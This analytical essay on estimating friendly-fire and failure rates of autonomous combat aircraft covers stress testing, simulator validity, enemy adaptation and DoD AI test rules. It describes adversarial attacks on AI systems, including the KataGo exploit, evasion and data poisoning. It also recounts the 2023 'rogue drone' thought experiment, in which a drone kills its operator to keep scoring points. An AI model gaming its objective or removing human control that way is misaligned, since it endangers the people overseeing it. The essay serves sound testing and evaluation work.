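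Each round reaches conditions about ten times rarer than the last. If the engineers do this four times and find that the aircraft fires in 20% of the final batch, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. They would need about 5,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would produce one failure in 50,000 runs on average. The method works well if the gap narrows steadily as conditions get worse, but it can miss a failure in software that confidently classifies an aircraft as friendly and then, after a tiny change in the image, just as confidently classifies it as hostile.

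Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way for the system to fail. Engineers train a second program to control the conditions the aircraft faces, including the movements of other aircraft and the errors in its own sensors. The program earns points when the aircraft fails or comes close to failing, and loses points whenever it uses a disturbance that is improbable under the statistical model. Through trial and error, it learns to cause failures through plausible sequences of events. Collision avoidance was one of the method's first uses, according to Katz and colleagues, and engineers have since applied it to flight management systems and self-driving cars.

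### From finding a failure to estimating its rate

A search that finds a failure shows only that the failure is possible, even when the search program calculates how probable its scenario is. The program might find a sequence of events with a probability of 1 in 10 million, but thousands of slightly different sequences could lead to the same failure, and the failure rate depends on the sum of all their probabilities. One practical approach is to use adaptive stress testing to find the dangerous conditions and then importance sampling to estimate how often they lead to failure.

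The number of failures that a search finds is no better a guide to how often they will occur. Once the program has found one way to cause a failure, it can produce hundreds of variations on it. Suppose the engineers in the example report 500 friendly-fire cases, and 490 of them involve the same misreading of an aircraft seen from behind against low sun. They have found one flaw 490 times and perhaps ten others once each. A different program, or the same one left running for another week, would report a different total for an unchanged aircraft.

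Research on self-driving cars has drawn similar criticism. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so fail systems on tests they could not have passed. For example, a simulated driver may cut in so suddenly that braking can't prevent a crash. The paper also warns that a test can be too easy. If a car can pass a green light without changing speed, a tester can't tell whether it drove well or ignored the light.

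This objection is strong against using such failures to measure the software's competence, but weaker against counting them in a failure rate, because an accident in service hurts people whether or not better software could have prevented it. An evaluator should exclude scenarios that cannot occur, such as one in which a friendly fighter turns more tightly than any real aircraft can. Scenarios that could occur but that no pilot could handle should be included in the estimates for both the new aircraft and the crewed aircraft.

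Li and colleagues also challenge testers' time-saving assumption that a system which passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not behave so consistently. If the same is true of a combat aircraft, showing that it can recognise a friendly at long range in haze does not establish that it can do so at short range in clear air. Testers would have to check both, and any estimate that fills the gaps between tests by assuming that performance varies smoothly would be unreliable.

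### How far to trust the simulator

Every simulated failure rate depends on the statistical model behind it. In the importance sampling example, the engineers assumed that the dangerous condition arises in 1 mission in 20,000. If it actually arises in 1 in 2,000, their estimate of the failure rate is ten times too low, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

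The older collision avoidance system, TCAS, shows how an assumption can fail. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its advice. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the system's advice, and the two aircraft collided. The estimate applied only to encounters in which both crews followed the advice, so the collision does not necessarily show that the estimate was wrong.

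Flight tests help check such assumptions. During development of the airliner version of ACAS X, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if every one had gone perfectly, the team could have concluded from the 3/n rule only that the failure rate was below about 1%. They instead used the flights to compare the simulation with reality and correct it, and to find problems with the alerts. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary flying revealed further changes that the system needed.

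The car industry shares this worry. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large carmaker to list and rate their open questions about testing self-driving systems. How to validate a simulator and manage its differences from the real world ranked third of twelve, with 4.2 points out of 5. But of the 17 studies the team then selected for review, 16 were primarily about a different problem, generating critical scenarios.

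In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. They build a model of the system from data collected in one environment and calculate the highest probability of an unsafe run that the model allows. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the model still fits. They might find, for example, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 if the model fits, and that there is an 80% chance that it fits.

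An official who sees only the first half of that statement would badly misjudge the evidence, because the calculation sets no limit on the failure rate for the remaining 20%. Peper and colleagues tested their method on only two small problems, an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so it is far from ready for a combat aircraft. But an evaluator can report a simulated failure rate in the same two parts without using their mathematics.

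### Grading scenarios by their evidence

Evaluators often discuss failures that someone has thought of alongside failures that have happened. Four grades keep them apart.

| Grade | What the evidence establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Somebody can describe how the failure might happen | The "rogue drone" story of 2023 |
| Simulated | The software fails in a model of the situation | The friendly-fire failure in the invented example |
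| Flown | A real aircraft fails in real conditions | The F-22 computer failure of 2007 |
| Seen in combat | The failure occurs in war, with real crews under pressure | The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 |

The first case shows how easily people can put a scenario in the wrong grade. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone with orders to destroy enemy air defences. In his account, the drone scored points for each target, but a human operator could forbid an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to control it. News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a simulation.

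The Air Force denied the story within a day. Its spokesperson called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", Air Force Times reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton also said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible.

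He had a point, since designers have to anticipate failures that no one has observed. A plausible story is a good reason to write a test, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Nobody could have told from this one how often such a drone would attack its operator, or whether any real software would do so.

Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even if a simulation of this kind had really been run, it would have been a reason to fix the drone, not abandon it. Tests exist to find such behaviour, he writes, and developers who expect a public outcry over every failure will report fewer of them. This is persuasive for an aircraft still in development, but it does not settle how to treat a failure that remains when the air force wants to deploy the aircraft. Wood accepts that some failures are intolerable in a deployed system.

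His article also describes a failure that happened in flight. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The aircraft made it home, and engineers soon fixed the fault, which seems to have come from code that could not handle the change of date. No number of flights within the continental United States would have revealed the fault. The failure rate was close to zero for aircraft that stayed on one side of the line and very high for those that crossed it.

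A higher grade makes it more certain that a failure is real, but it doesn't make the failure more frequent or severe. A thousand good simulations may give a better estimate of frequency than one combat incident, which might have been a freak event or the first of many. The grade is mainly useful for deciding what to do next. The engineers in the example should try to reproduce their friendly-fire failure with the aircraft's real sensors before they rely on a simulated rate.

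### The expected number of failures in the example

The figures for the invented aircraft now give a rate. The dangerous condition arises in 1 mission in 20,000, and the aircraft then fires 40% of the time:

1/20,000 × 0.4 = 2 in 100,000 missions

The air force should expect 0.2 wrongful engagements from this cause over the planned 10,000 missions, or an 18% chance of at least one. At this rate, the chance of seeing the failure in 300 test missions was only 0.6%, so its absence from the tests is unsurprising.

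The estimate of how often the aircraft fires when the condition occurs is more reliable than the estimate of how often the condition occurs. Engineers can simulate the condition as often as they like. If the aircraft fires in 400 of 1,000 runs, the 40% is accurate to within about three percentage points, provided that the simulator is realistic. The frequency of the condition has to be estimated from real-world data. Suppose the air force searched the records of 100,000 earlier missions and found the condition in five. The 95% confidence interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the expected number of wrongful engagements could be from 0.06 to 0.47. Searching more mission records would therefore improve the estimate much more than running more simulations.

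The estimate also covers only one scenario. The only statistical limit on all wrongful engagements combined comes from the 300 flights, which allow for up to 100 in 10,000 missions. Almost nobody would expect that many, but the evidence that the total is close to 0.2 comes from the thoroughness of the search and the engineers' knowledge of the design, not from a count of missions.

### Exposure and the Patriot shootdowns

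During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot, a highly automated, ground-based air defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. CNAS (2017) attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained the shootdowns partly by the scale of the operation. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over an area with some 60 Patriot fire units. The units therefore had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. Over the same period, about 30 days of combat, the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, according to SpaceNews.

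The figures give several possible failure rates for the same two shootdowns. The last column uses the probability levels from the Department of Defense's safety standard.

| Measure of exposure | Amount | Rate of shootdowns | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights seen by units (60 units × 41,000 flights, if each unit saw every flight) | 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million | Improbable |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | Remote |
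| Days in action (60 units × 30 days) | 1,800 | 1 in 900 | Occasional |
| Engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft) | 11 | 1 in 5.5 | Frequent |

All the rows are arithmetically correct, but they are not equally useful. The number of friendly flights is probably the best measure for an air force that wants to predict future shootdowns, because the air force can estimate that number for a new campaign and the danger grows with each flight. The share of engagements is more useful to a commander deciding whether to trust the system when it recommends a shot. With so few real targets and so many friendly aircraft, a large share of even an accurate system's alarms will be false. A system that misidentified only 1 friendly flight in 10,000 would have flagged about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine missiles.

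The Army had seen the problem in flight tests before the war in Iraq. CBS News reported that the Patriot kept targeting friendly aircraft in tests during the 1990s, with real pilots in the air and soldiers at the controls but no live missiles. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of friendly fire in the early part of the decade. Those tests could not have shown how many friendly aircraft the system would encounter in the war, but war planners could estimate that number.

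The board also found that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that the units could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors. It wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. Correcting these problems would reduce the chance of an error in each encounter, while safe corridors for friendly aircraft would reduce the number of encounters.

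Exposure matters even more for a collaborative combat aircraft, because it spends whole missions beside the crewed fighters it might mistake for enemies. In the invented example, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.2 over 10,000 missions. If the air force found the aircraft useful and flew 100,000 missions, the expected number would rise to two at the same failure rate.

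## Weighing failures that an opponent can bring about

In the example air force's records, the condition that makes the new aircraft fire on friendly forces arises in 1 mission in 20,000. That figure reflects weather, flight paths and luck, but an enemy who discovers the condition has a strong reason to create it deliberately. If the enemy can do so in 1 mission in 20, the condition becomes 1,000 times as common, even though the software hasn't changed. An evaluator therefore needs a second estimate of how often the condition would arise, based on what an enemy could learn and do.

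### A game in which the opponent chooses the conditions

Suppose the air force can fly the aircraft with its current software or with a more cautious version that waits for a second sensor to confirm each target. The opponent chooses whether a mission takes place under ordinary conditions or under the dangerous condition. To give the game a single score, the table counts only completed missions and treats an attack on friendly forces like any other failed mission. The figures are invented.

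| Software | Completed in ordinary conditions | Completed in the dangerous condition | Average if the condition arises in 1 mission in 20,000 | Result if the opponent chooses freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 92% | 20% | 92.0% | 20% |
| Cautious | 88% | 80% | 88.0% | 80% |

An evaluator who averages over a fixed mix of conditions will rate the current software four percentage points higher. The current software does 72 points worse in the dangerous condition, but that condition occurs in only 1 mission in 20,000, so it lowers the average by less than a hundredth of a point. If an opponent can choose the condition freely, the ranking reverses, because they will pick the dangerous one every time. The evaluator who averages assumes that the conditions stay the same whichever software the air force flies, but in the game the opponent studies the aircraft before choosing.

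Few opponents have a completely free choice, though. If they can create the dangerous condition in a share *s* of missions, the completion rates in per cent are:

current software: 92 − 72*s*

cautious software: 88 − 8*s*

The two are equal when *s* is 4/64, or 1 mission in 16. If the opponent can create the condition in 5% of missions, the current software is still slightly better, at 88.4% against 87.6%. At 10% it is worse, at 84.8% against 87.2%. An evaluator who considered only the worst case would choose the cautious software in both situations, while one who used the condition's natural frequency would choose the current software in both. The right choice depends on how often this enemy could create the condition, and estimating that requires intelligence analysts as much as statisticians.

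### What an exploitable weakness adds

The expected number of wrongful engagements that an opponent causes is a product of four quantities:

chance that the opponent discovers the weakness × share of missions in which they create the condition × chance that the aircraft then fires × missions flown before a fix

In the example, the opponent can create the condition in 5% of missions, and the aircraft then fires 40% of the time, so 2% of missions end in a wrongful engagement. If the opponent knows of the weakness from the start and nobody ever fixes it, the air force should expect 200 wrongful engagements in 10,000 missions. If instead the opponent has a 30% chance of discovering the weakness, and the air force fixes the software after 100 missions under attack, the expected number of wrongful engagements from attacks is 0.3 × 0.02 × 100, or 0.6. Adding the 0.2 expected from accidents gives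 a total of 0.8. This is slightly too high, because a fix would also prevent some of the accidents.

| Chance of discovery | Share of missions with the condition | Missions before a fix | Expected additional wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 100 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 5% | 100 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 2 |
| 30% | 5% | 1,000 | 6 |
| 100% | 5% | 10,000 | 200 |

The second column already reflects what an opponent must risk or use up to create the condition, so this is not a separate factor. An enemy will create the condition at every opportunity if it takes little risk or effort, but rarely if it means risking two fighters. They might also wait until the first day of an offensive to exploit the weakness, in which case months of missions without a failure would be little evidence of whether they had found it.

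An expected value of 0.6 also does not show how the risk is distributed. There is a 70% chance that the opponent never finds the weakness, and a 30% chance that they find it and cause about two wrongful engagements on average. The overall chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 26%.

The chance of discovery is the least certain number in the calculation. No air force has a record of how often its enemies have found flaws of this kind, so the 30% is a judgement, and a programme should show how the result changes if that judgement is wrong. The time to a fix is easier to estimate, and the air force has some control over it. If a fix takes 1,000 missions, even a 5% chance of discovery adds one expected wrongful engagement, compared with 0.6 for a 30% chance and a fix after 100 missions. An air force that relies on secrecy and repairs its software slowly can therefore expect more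 wrongful engagements than one that assumes discovery is likely and repairs it quickly.

### How opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides unusually clear evidence of what an adapted opponent can do to a strong program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

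The attacking program beat KataGo by luring it into serious blunders, even though the attacker itself lost to amateurs. KataGo could beat professionals, so no ranking based on ordinary games would have predicted the result. KataGo lost despite having trained by playing against itself, which might seem to prepare a program for hostile opponents. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

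The researchers' first attack tricked KataGo into ending games too early. They stopped it by adding a simple rule, which did not make KataGo noticeably weaker. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it learned to exploit a different weakness, involving groups of stones that form a ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo did not search ahead, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

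Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three broader defences against this second weakness. KataGo's developers had already built the first by adding examples of the losing positions to its training. The original attacker never beat the resulting version, but after the researchers retrained the attacker with 8% of the computing used for the defence, it won 92% of games. For the second defence, they trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to learn. A newly trained attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games at one setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. For the third, they used a different type of neural network inside the program, but it lost to the same kind of attack.

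Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. Human players found the differences subtle and each variation about as easy to counter as the last. This is the most worrying result for an evaluator, because a defended program that beat every known version of the attack had still not learned to counter that kind of attack in general.

The example assumes that one fix ends the problem. Suppose instead that after each fix the opponent has a 50% chance of finding a variation that works equally well for another 100 missions. The expected addition becomes 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 1.2. If the chance is 90%, the expected addition becomes 6. To estimate this chance, a test team would have to try new attacks on the repaired software, because repeating only the original scenario doesn't measure it.

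The defences still had some value. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the same research group, reports that a new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at one superhuman setting, but only 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. A defence that makes an attack succeed less often, or makes it harder to develop, reduces the expected number of failures even if it doesn't remove the weakness.

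An enemy air force would probably have a harder time finding such failures than the Go researchers did. The researchers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, and losing did them no harm. An enemy who can study the aircraft only in combat gets few attempts, with imperfect information, and may not survive them. But an enemy who obtained a working copy of the software would have much the same advantages as the researchers. Even keeping the software secret would not protect the aircraft completely, because the attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out unaided.

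Finding such weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search method called MADRID that finds situations in which game-playing programs do badly, without first training an attacker. The method is fast and does not depend on how the program works. Testers could use such methods to find weaknesses before an enemy does, but an enemy with a copy of the software could use them too.

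### Jamming in Ukraine and simulated dogfights

In the war in Ukraine, an opponent adapted to Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself using satellite navigation and onboard motion sensors. In 2014 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had judged a new version of the shell effective and suitable for use, with an estimated reliability of 97% against a requirement of 90%.

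In Ukraine, satellite-guided artillery shells worked well at first but became less effective as Russian forces adapted, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Confidential Ukrainian studies attributed most of the decline to jamming of satellite signals. The studies covered nearly 3,000 shells, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post. At those rates, the number of shells a gun crew needed for each hit rose from about two to about 17. Ukraine's military then stopped using the shells, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

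The fall to 6% does not prove that the 2014 test's 97% was wrong, because a shell can function reliably and still miss if it receives a false or weak signal. The data for the later months were also incomplete. Even so, the January hit rate was accurate only against an enemy who had not yet adapted, and a planner who treated it as a fixed property of the shell would have been wrong by a factor of nine within seven months.

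There is less published evidence from simulated air combat. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a program that fought simulated close-range dogfights in a tournament run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 but finished second in the tournament, so a perfect record against one skilled human was not enough to make it the best entrant.

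*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a program trained to fly an uncrewed fighter against eight opponent strategies from 400 random starting positions. The program did well overall against all eight, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions. The opponents were unfamiliar to it, but they followed preset rules and did not search for its weaknesses. An opponent trained to exploit those weaknesses would probably cause larger drops, though this test cannot show how much larger.

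### One flaw across a whole fleet

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a flawed autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody stopped it. He added that if other weapons of the same type shared the flaw, large numbers could fail at the same time, with potentially catastrophic consequences. This is a severe form of the common-cause problem, and an opponent who can trigger the failures makes it worse by choosing when they happen.

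Defenders of shared software can reply that it spreads repairs as well as flaws. Once engineers have a fix, they can load it onto every aircraft, where it will stay. An air force has to teach a lesson to each pilot, and some will still get it wrong under pressure. The reply is sound, but it leaves out the time a fix takes. Commanders can warn pilots about a new enemy trick at the next briefing, while engineers have to diagnose a software flaw, then write and test a fix before anyone can load it.

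The damage done before a fix depends on the size of the fleet. If ten aircraft each fly one mission a day, the 100 missions in the example take ten days. A fleet of 500, the number the US Air Force wants by 2032, would fly them in less than five hours. If the fix still took ten days, the larger fleet would fly 5,000 missions first, and the expected addition would rise from 0.6 to 30. The air force could avoid most of this by grounding the fleet after the first incident. But the enemy would then have taken 500 aircraft out of the war by exploiting a single weakness, and may have intended to do so.

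Another option is to run a different program on each half of the fleet. Suppose each program has one weakness of the kind in the example, and the opponent has an independent 30% chance of finding each weakness. The expected addition is still 0.6, because there are twice as many weaknesses and each affects half as many aircraft. But the chance that the whole fleet is exploitable falls from 30% to 9%. An air force that fears disastrous losses in one day more than scattered losses would gain a lot from this.

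The gain depends on the two programs having different weaknesses. The Go attack worked on several programs by different developers, and it still worked when the type of neural network changed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the common cause is the training method, in which a program plays only against itself. Buying software from two companies may therefore protect less than it appears to if both companies trained their programs in a similar way or in the same simulator. A test team can check this by trying every attack that succeeds against one program on the other.

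### What US testers are required to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for testing weapons that use artificial intelligence. Unlike the department's guidebook, it is binding. Adversarial tests are part of live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons have the intended effect. These tests must include evasion (deceiving the system so that it produces a wrong result), data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it), and attempts to question the system for information and to extract information from it. Testers must consider attacks on the system's data, model and sensors.

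The general rules also require testers to look for possible errors and vulnerabilities and evaluate their consequences. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, which includes unfamiliar cases and allows for erroneous inputs. The Go results show why developers shouldn't see this data, since a developer who knows which attacks are coming can prepare the software for those and leave it open to others.

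However, the manual as issued in December 2024 does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, for which the department considered its test procedures not yet mature. The neural networks that flew the XQ-58A in 2023 were trained by reinforcement learning, as were the Go programs. The manual therefore leaves out one of the methods most likely to produce a skilful autonomous fighter, although that method has well-documented weaknesses against opponents that have adapted to it.

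In cyber testing, US operational testers usually work in two stages. First they examine the system with the programme's cooperation and list its weaknesses. Then a red team, playing the enemy, attacks the system while its normal users try to carry out a mission, and the testers record the effect on the mission. This suits an autonomous aircraft well, because how serious a weakness looks in the software may be a poor guide to its effect on a real mission.

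The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach in its guidebook. It advises testers to repeat their attacks as they learn more about the system, vary their methods, and check each layer of defence. The department also wants red teams to keep attacking aircraft after they enter service. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for both continuous testing and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do. Without that assessment, a red team may spend years imitating methods the enemy no longer uses.

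The results then contribute to the official findings on whether the system is effective in its missions, suitable for its users, able to survive attack and lethal to its targets. Under the manual, testers judging effectiveness must consider the effects on survivability and lethality, so a weakness found by the red team is relevant to more than one finding. But the manual sets no rate of failure under attack that would disqualify a system, so two evaluators could follow every rule and still reach different verdicts on the same aircraft.

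Evaluators would at least need to keep the red team's missions separate from the others. Suppose that a red team creates the dangerous condition in 50 extra missions, and the example aircraft issues a command to fire on a friendly in 20 of them. Combined with the 300 ordinary missions, these give a failure rate of 5.7%. If the red team had flown only ten such missions, with four failures, the combined rate for the same aircraft would have been 1.3%. In both cases, the aircraft issues the command in 40% of the missions where the red team has created the condition. Evaluators can use that figure in the calculation above, along with separate estimates of how often a real opponent would create the condition.

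### Which simulated opponents are realistic enough to count

A red team can make any aircraft fail if it has powers that no enemy has. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the assumptions behind an adversarial test may not match real threats, but its guidebook's section on such tests gives no standard for deciding when they match well enough.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle as adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars. Its program changes the movements of other vehicles to cause a crash, with an adjustable penalty for movements that depart from recorded traffic. A separate filter rejects vehicles that are off the road or have no plausible conflict with the car. In tests on two driving datasets, the method found 9% more collisions than the best existing methods on one and up to 21% more on the other, while keeping the traffic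 realistic.

Penalising unusual behaviour in a search for failures works for traffic because most drivers are not trying to cause a crash. Applied to an enemy pilot, the same penalty could exclude the most dangerous cases. The program that beat the Go program KataGo played bizarre moves that no competent player would choose, and a search that penalised departures from normal play would have avoided them. The evaluator should ask whether an enemy could take an action and would gain from it, however unusual it looks.

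Wang and colleagues attacked the Go program KataGo with a program that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They contrast this with another attack on KataGo, in which researchers added two moves to the board. They point out that an attacker who could force an opponent to make particular moves would have easier ways to win. The same reasoning applies to a combat aircraft. If a scenario requires the enemy to control the aircraft's sensors from inside, that enemy could simply crash the aircraft, and the scenario is little evidence of how the aircraft identifies targets.

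An evaluator also has to decide how much the simulated opponent may know. The Go researchers could run KataGo on any position, but could not see the numbers inside its network. A test team could begin with an opponent who has only watched the aircraft, then try one who has recovered a wreck, and finally one with a running copy of the software. If only the last one succeeds, the chance that an enemy will find the weakness depends mainly on how well the air force protects its software. If the first one succeeds, the evaluator should assume that a capable enemy will find it.

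Unrealistic opponents can also make an aircraft look better than it is. In the 2024 dogfight study, some of the simulated opponents had a built-in protection related to height, and the researchers concluded that their program had learned to exploit it to win. A real pilot might not behave the same way, so some of those wins may reflect the opponent's programming more than the aircraft's skill.

### The objection that every weapon has a counter

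Some would say that rejecting any aircraft an adapted opponent could defeat sets an impossible standard, because it would rule out every aircraft ever built. Air forces use missiles, radars and pilots even though opponents can decoy missiles, jam radars and deceive pilots. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, describes the same pattern in software. Researchers build a defence against one attack, others find a way round it, and the cycle repeats, because an attacker needs only one opening that the defender has missed.

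The objection refutes an absolute rule, but it doesn't show that exploitable weaknesses should carry little weight. Excalibur was useful even though it had a counter, since more than half of the shells hit at first. When the counter worked, though, the shell usually just missed, and a miss saves the enemy one target. In the invented example, the counter makes the aircraft attack its own side, which destroys a friendly unit and gives every fighter crew nearby a reason to distrust its autonomous wingman.

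What an opponent must spend or risk to counter a weapon also matters. Russian forces had to build, power and position jammers to defeat satellite guidance, and an army can look for jammers and attack them. A counter that forces the enemy to spend heavily or expose valuable equipment may even benefit the side whose weapon provoked it. In the Go results, by contrast, the attack took a small fraction of the resources that the defence did. If the same is true of an aircraft's software, the air force will keep losing the contest even if it fixes every flaw it learns about.

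Tseng and colleagues also suggest that a program should not make losing blunders that a human would not make. KataGo failed this standard, since amateurs could easily handle the positions that defeated it. An air force could apply the standard by putting experienced pilots in a simulator under the same dangerous condition. If they also fired on the friendly 40% of the time, the hazard would be one of air combat in general rather than specific to the new aircraft. If they almost never fired, buying the aircraft would have given the enemy a new way to cause friendly fire.

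## Comparing the aircraft with crewed aircraft and with waiting

An air force that rejects an autonomous combat aircraft still has to fly the same missions, and whatever it sends instead will also fail sometimes. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the failure rate alone whether to field the aircraft. The example aircraft would accidentally fire on a friendly about twice in 100,000 missions, which is better than an alternative that would do so ten times but worse than one that would do so once.

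The most familiar alternative to the autonomous aircraft is a crewed fighter. The air force may also have remotely piloted drones, or automated weapons whose crews approve each shot. Or it can field the autonomous aircraft later, after more testing, and until then fly the missions with what it already has.

The choice of alternative changes what the comparison measures. Comparing the new aircraft with a crewed fighter measures the benefit of having nobody on board as well as the effect of the software. A remotely piloted aircraft also has nobody on board, so comparing the new aircraft with it shows what the autonomy adds. Suppose a remotely piloted version of the example aircraft would complete 88% of missions, because an enemy sometimes jams its radio link, and would have the same rate of wrongful engagements as a crewed fighter. Over 10,000 missions, the autonomous aircraft would then complete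 400 more than the remotely piloted version, compared with 700 more than the crewed fighter.

### Friendly fire with people in control

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second Super Hornet and missed, and its crew targeted a third without firing, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni force then attacking the carrier group. The ship's datalink and its system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on watch believed both were working.

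The Gettysburg's weapons were highly automated, but the captain made the decision to fire, and the Navy's investigators held him responsible. Human control did not prevent the error or quickly stop it. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

More recently, a crewed fighter may have shot down friendly aircraft. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, friendly forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six aviators survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, though investigators had not confirmed this. By early October, the US had lost three F-15Es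 to friendly fire in the war and one over Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

To use these incidents as a baseline, an evaluator needs a measure of exposure, and the published figures give only rough substitutes.

| Incident | Available measure of exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | More than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023 | 1 incident in more than 200 attempts |
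| F-15Es, 2026 | 2,000 strikes in the first four days | 1 incident in 2,000 strikes |
| F-15Es, 2026 | 200 fighters taking part | 1.5% of the fighters lost |

None of these is a rate per mission. The number of Houthi attacks reflects how often ships' crews had to make urgent decisions, but not how many friendly aircraft they recognised correctly. The number of strikes over Iran is an even poorer measure, because the F-15Es were shot down by Kuwaiti forces defending Kuwait, and the relevant number would be how often those forces encountered friendly aircraft. Stopping the count on 3 March, the day after the shootdown, also makes friendly fire look more common than it would over the whole war.

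The example's crewed baseline, one wrongful engagement per 100,000 missions, is more clear-cut than anything in these records. Even so, if that rate comes from a single incident in 100,000 missions, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of wrongful engagements in 10,000 missions runs from 0.003 to 0.56. The new aircraft's estimate of 0.2 lies inside that range, so the air force can't be sure which is more dangerous.

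The conditions also have to match. The Gettysburg's crew made their mistake at night, under attack and with faulty equipment. Comparing their record with tests in which an autonomous aircraft had working sensors and a reliable datalink would make the software look better than it is. A fairer test would give pilots and software the same simulated mission with the same faults.

### Accident rates

Accident records are easier to use because the US military logs its flying hours. It calls an accident Class A if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs at least $2.5 million. The Naval Safety Command (2026) reports 1.60 Class A aviation accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 1.31. By late August, the rate for fiscal year 2026 was 2.12.

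This latest rate comes from only 14 accidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.6, so the increase may be due to chance. Totals for the whole military also vary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports 54 Class A aviation accidents in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Adjusted for flying hours, the 2024 rate was 55% higher than four years earlier, according to PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). A new aircraft could therefore look safer than crewed aircraft in one year and more dangerous in the next, even if its own accident rate stayed the same. An average over several years is a steadier baseline if the flying was similar.

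The example aircraft crashes once in 2,000 missions. If each mission lasts two hours, that is 25 crashes per 100,000 flight hours, about 16 times the naval accident rate for 2025. The difference in financial losses is much smaller. Over 10,000 missions, the air force would lose five aircraft on average, worth $45 million in total. Crewed fighters with the naval accident rate would have an average of 0.32 accidents in the same 20,000 hours. If each accident destroyed an $80 million fighter, the expected loss would be about $26 million, and crews would sometimes die. An air force might well prefer the uncrewed aircraft despite its much higher crash rate.

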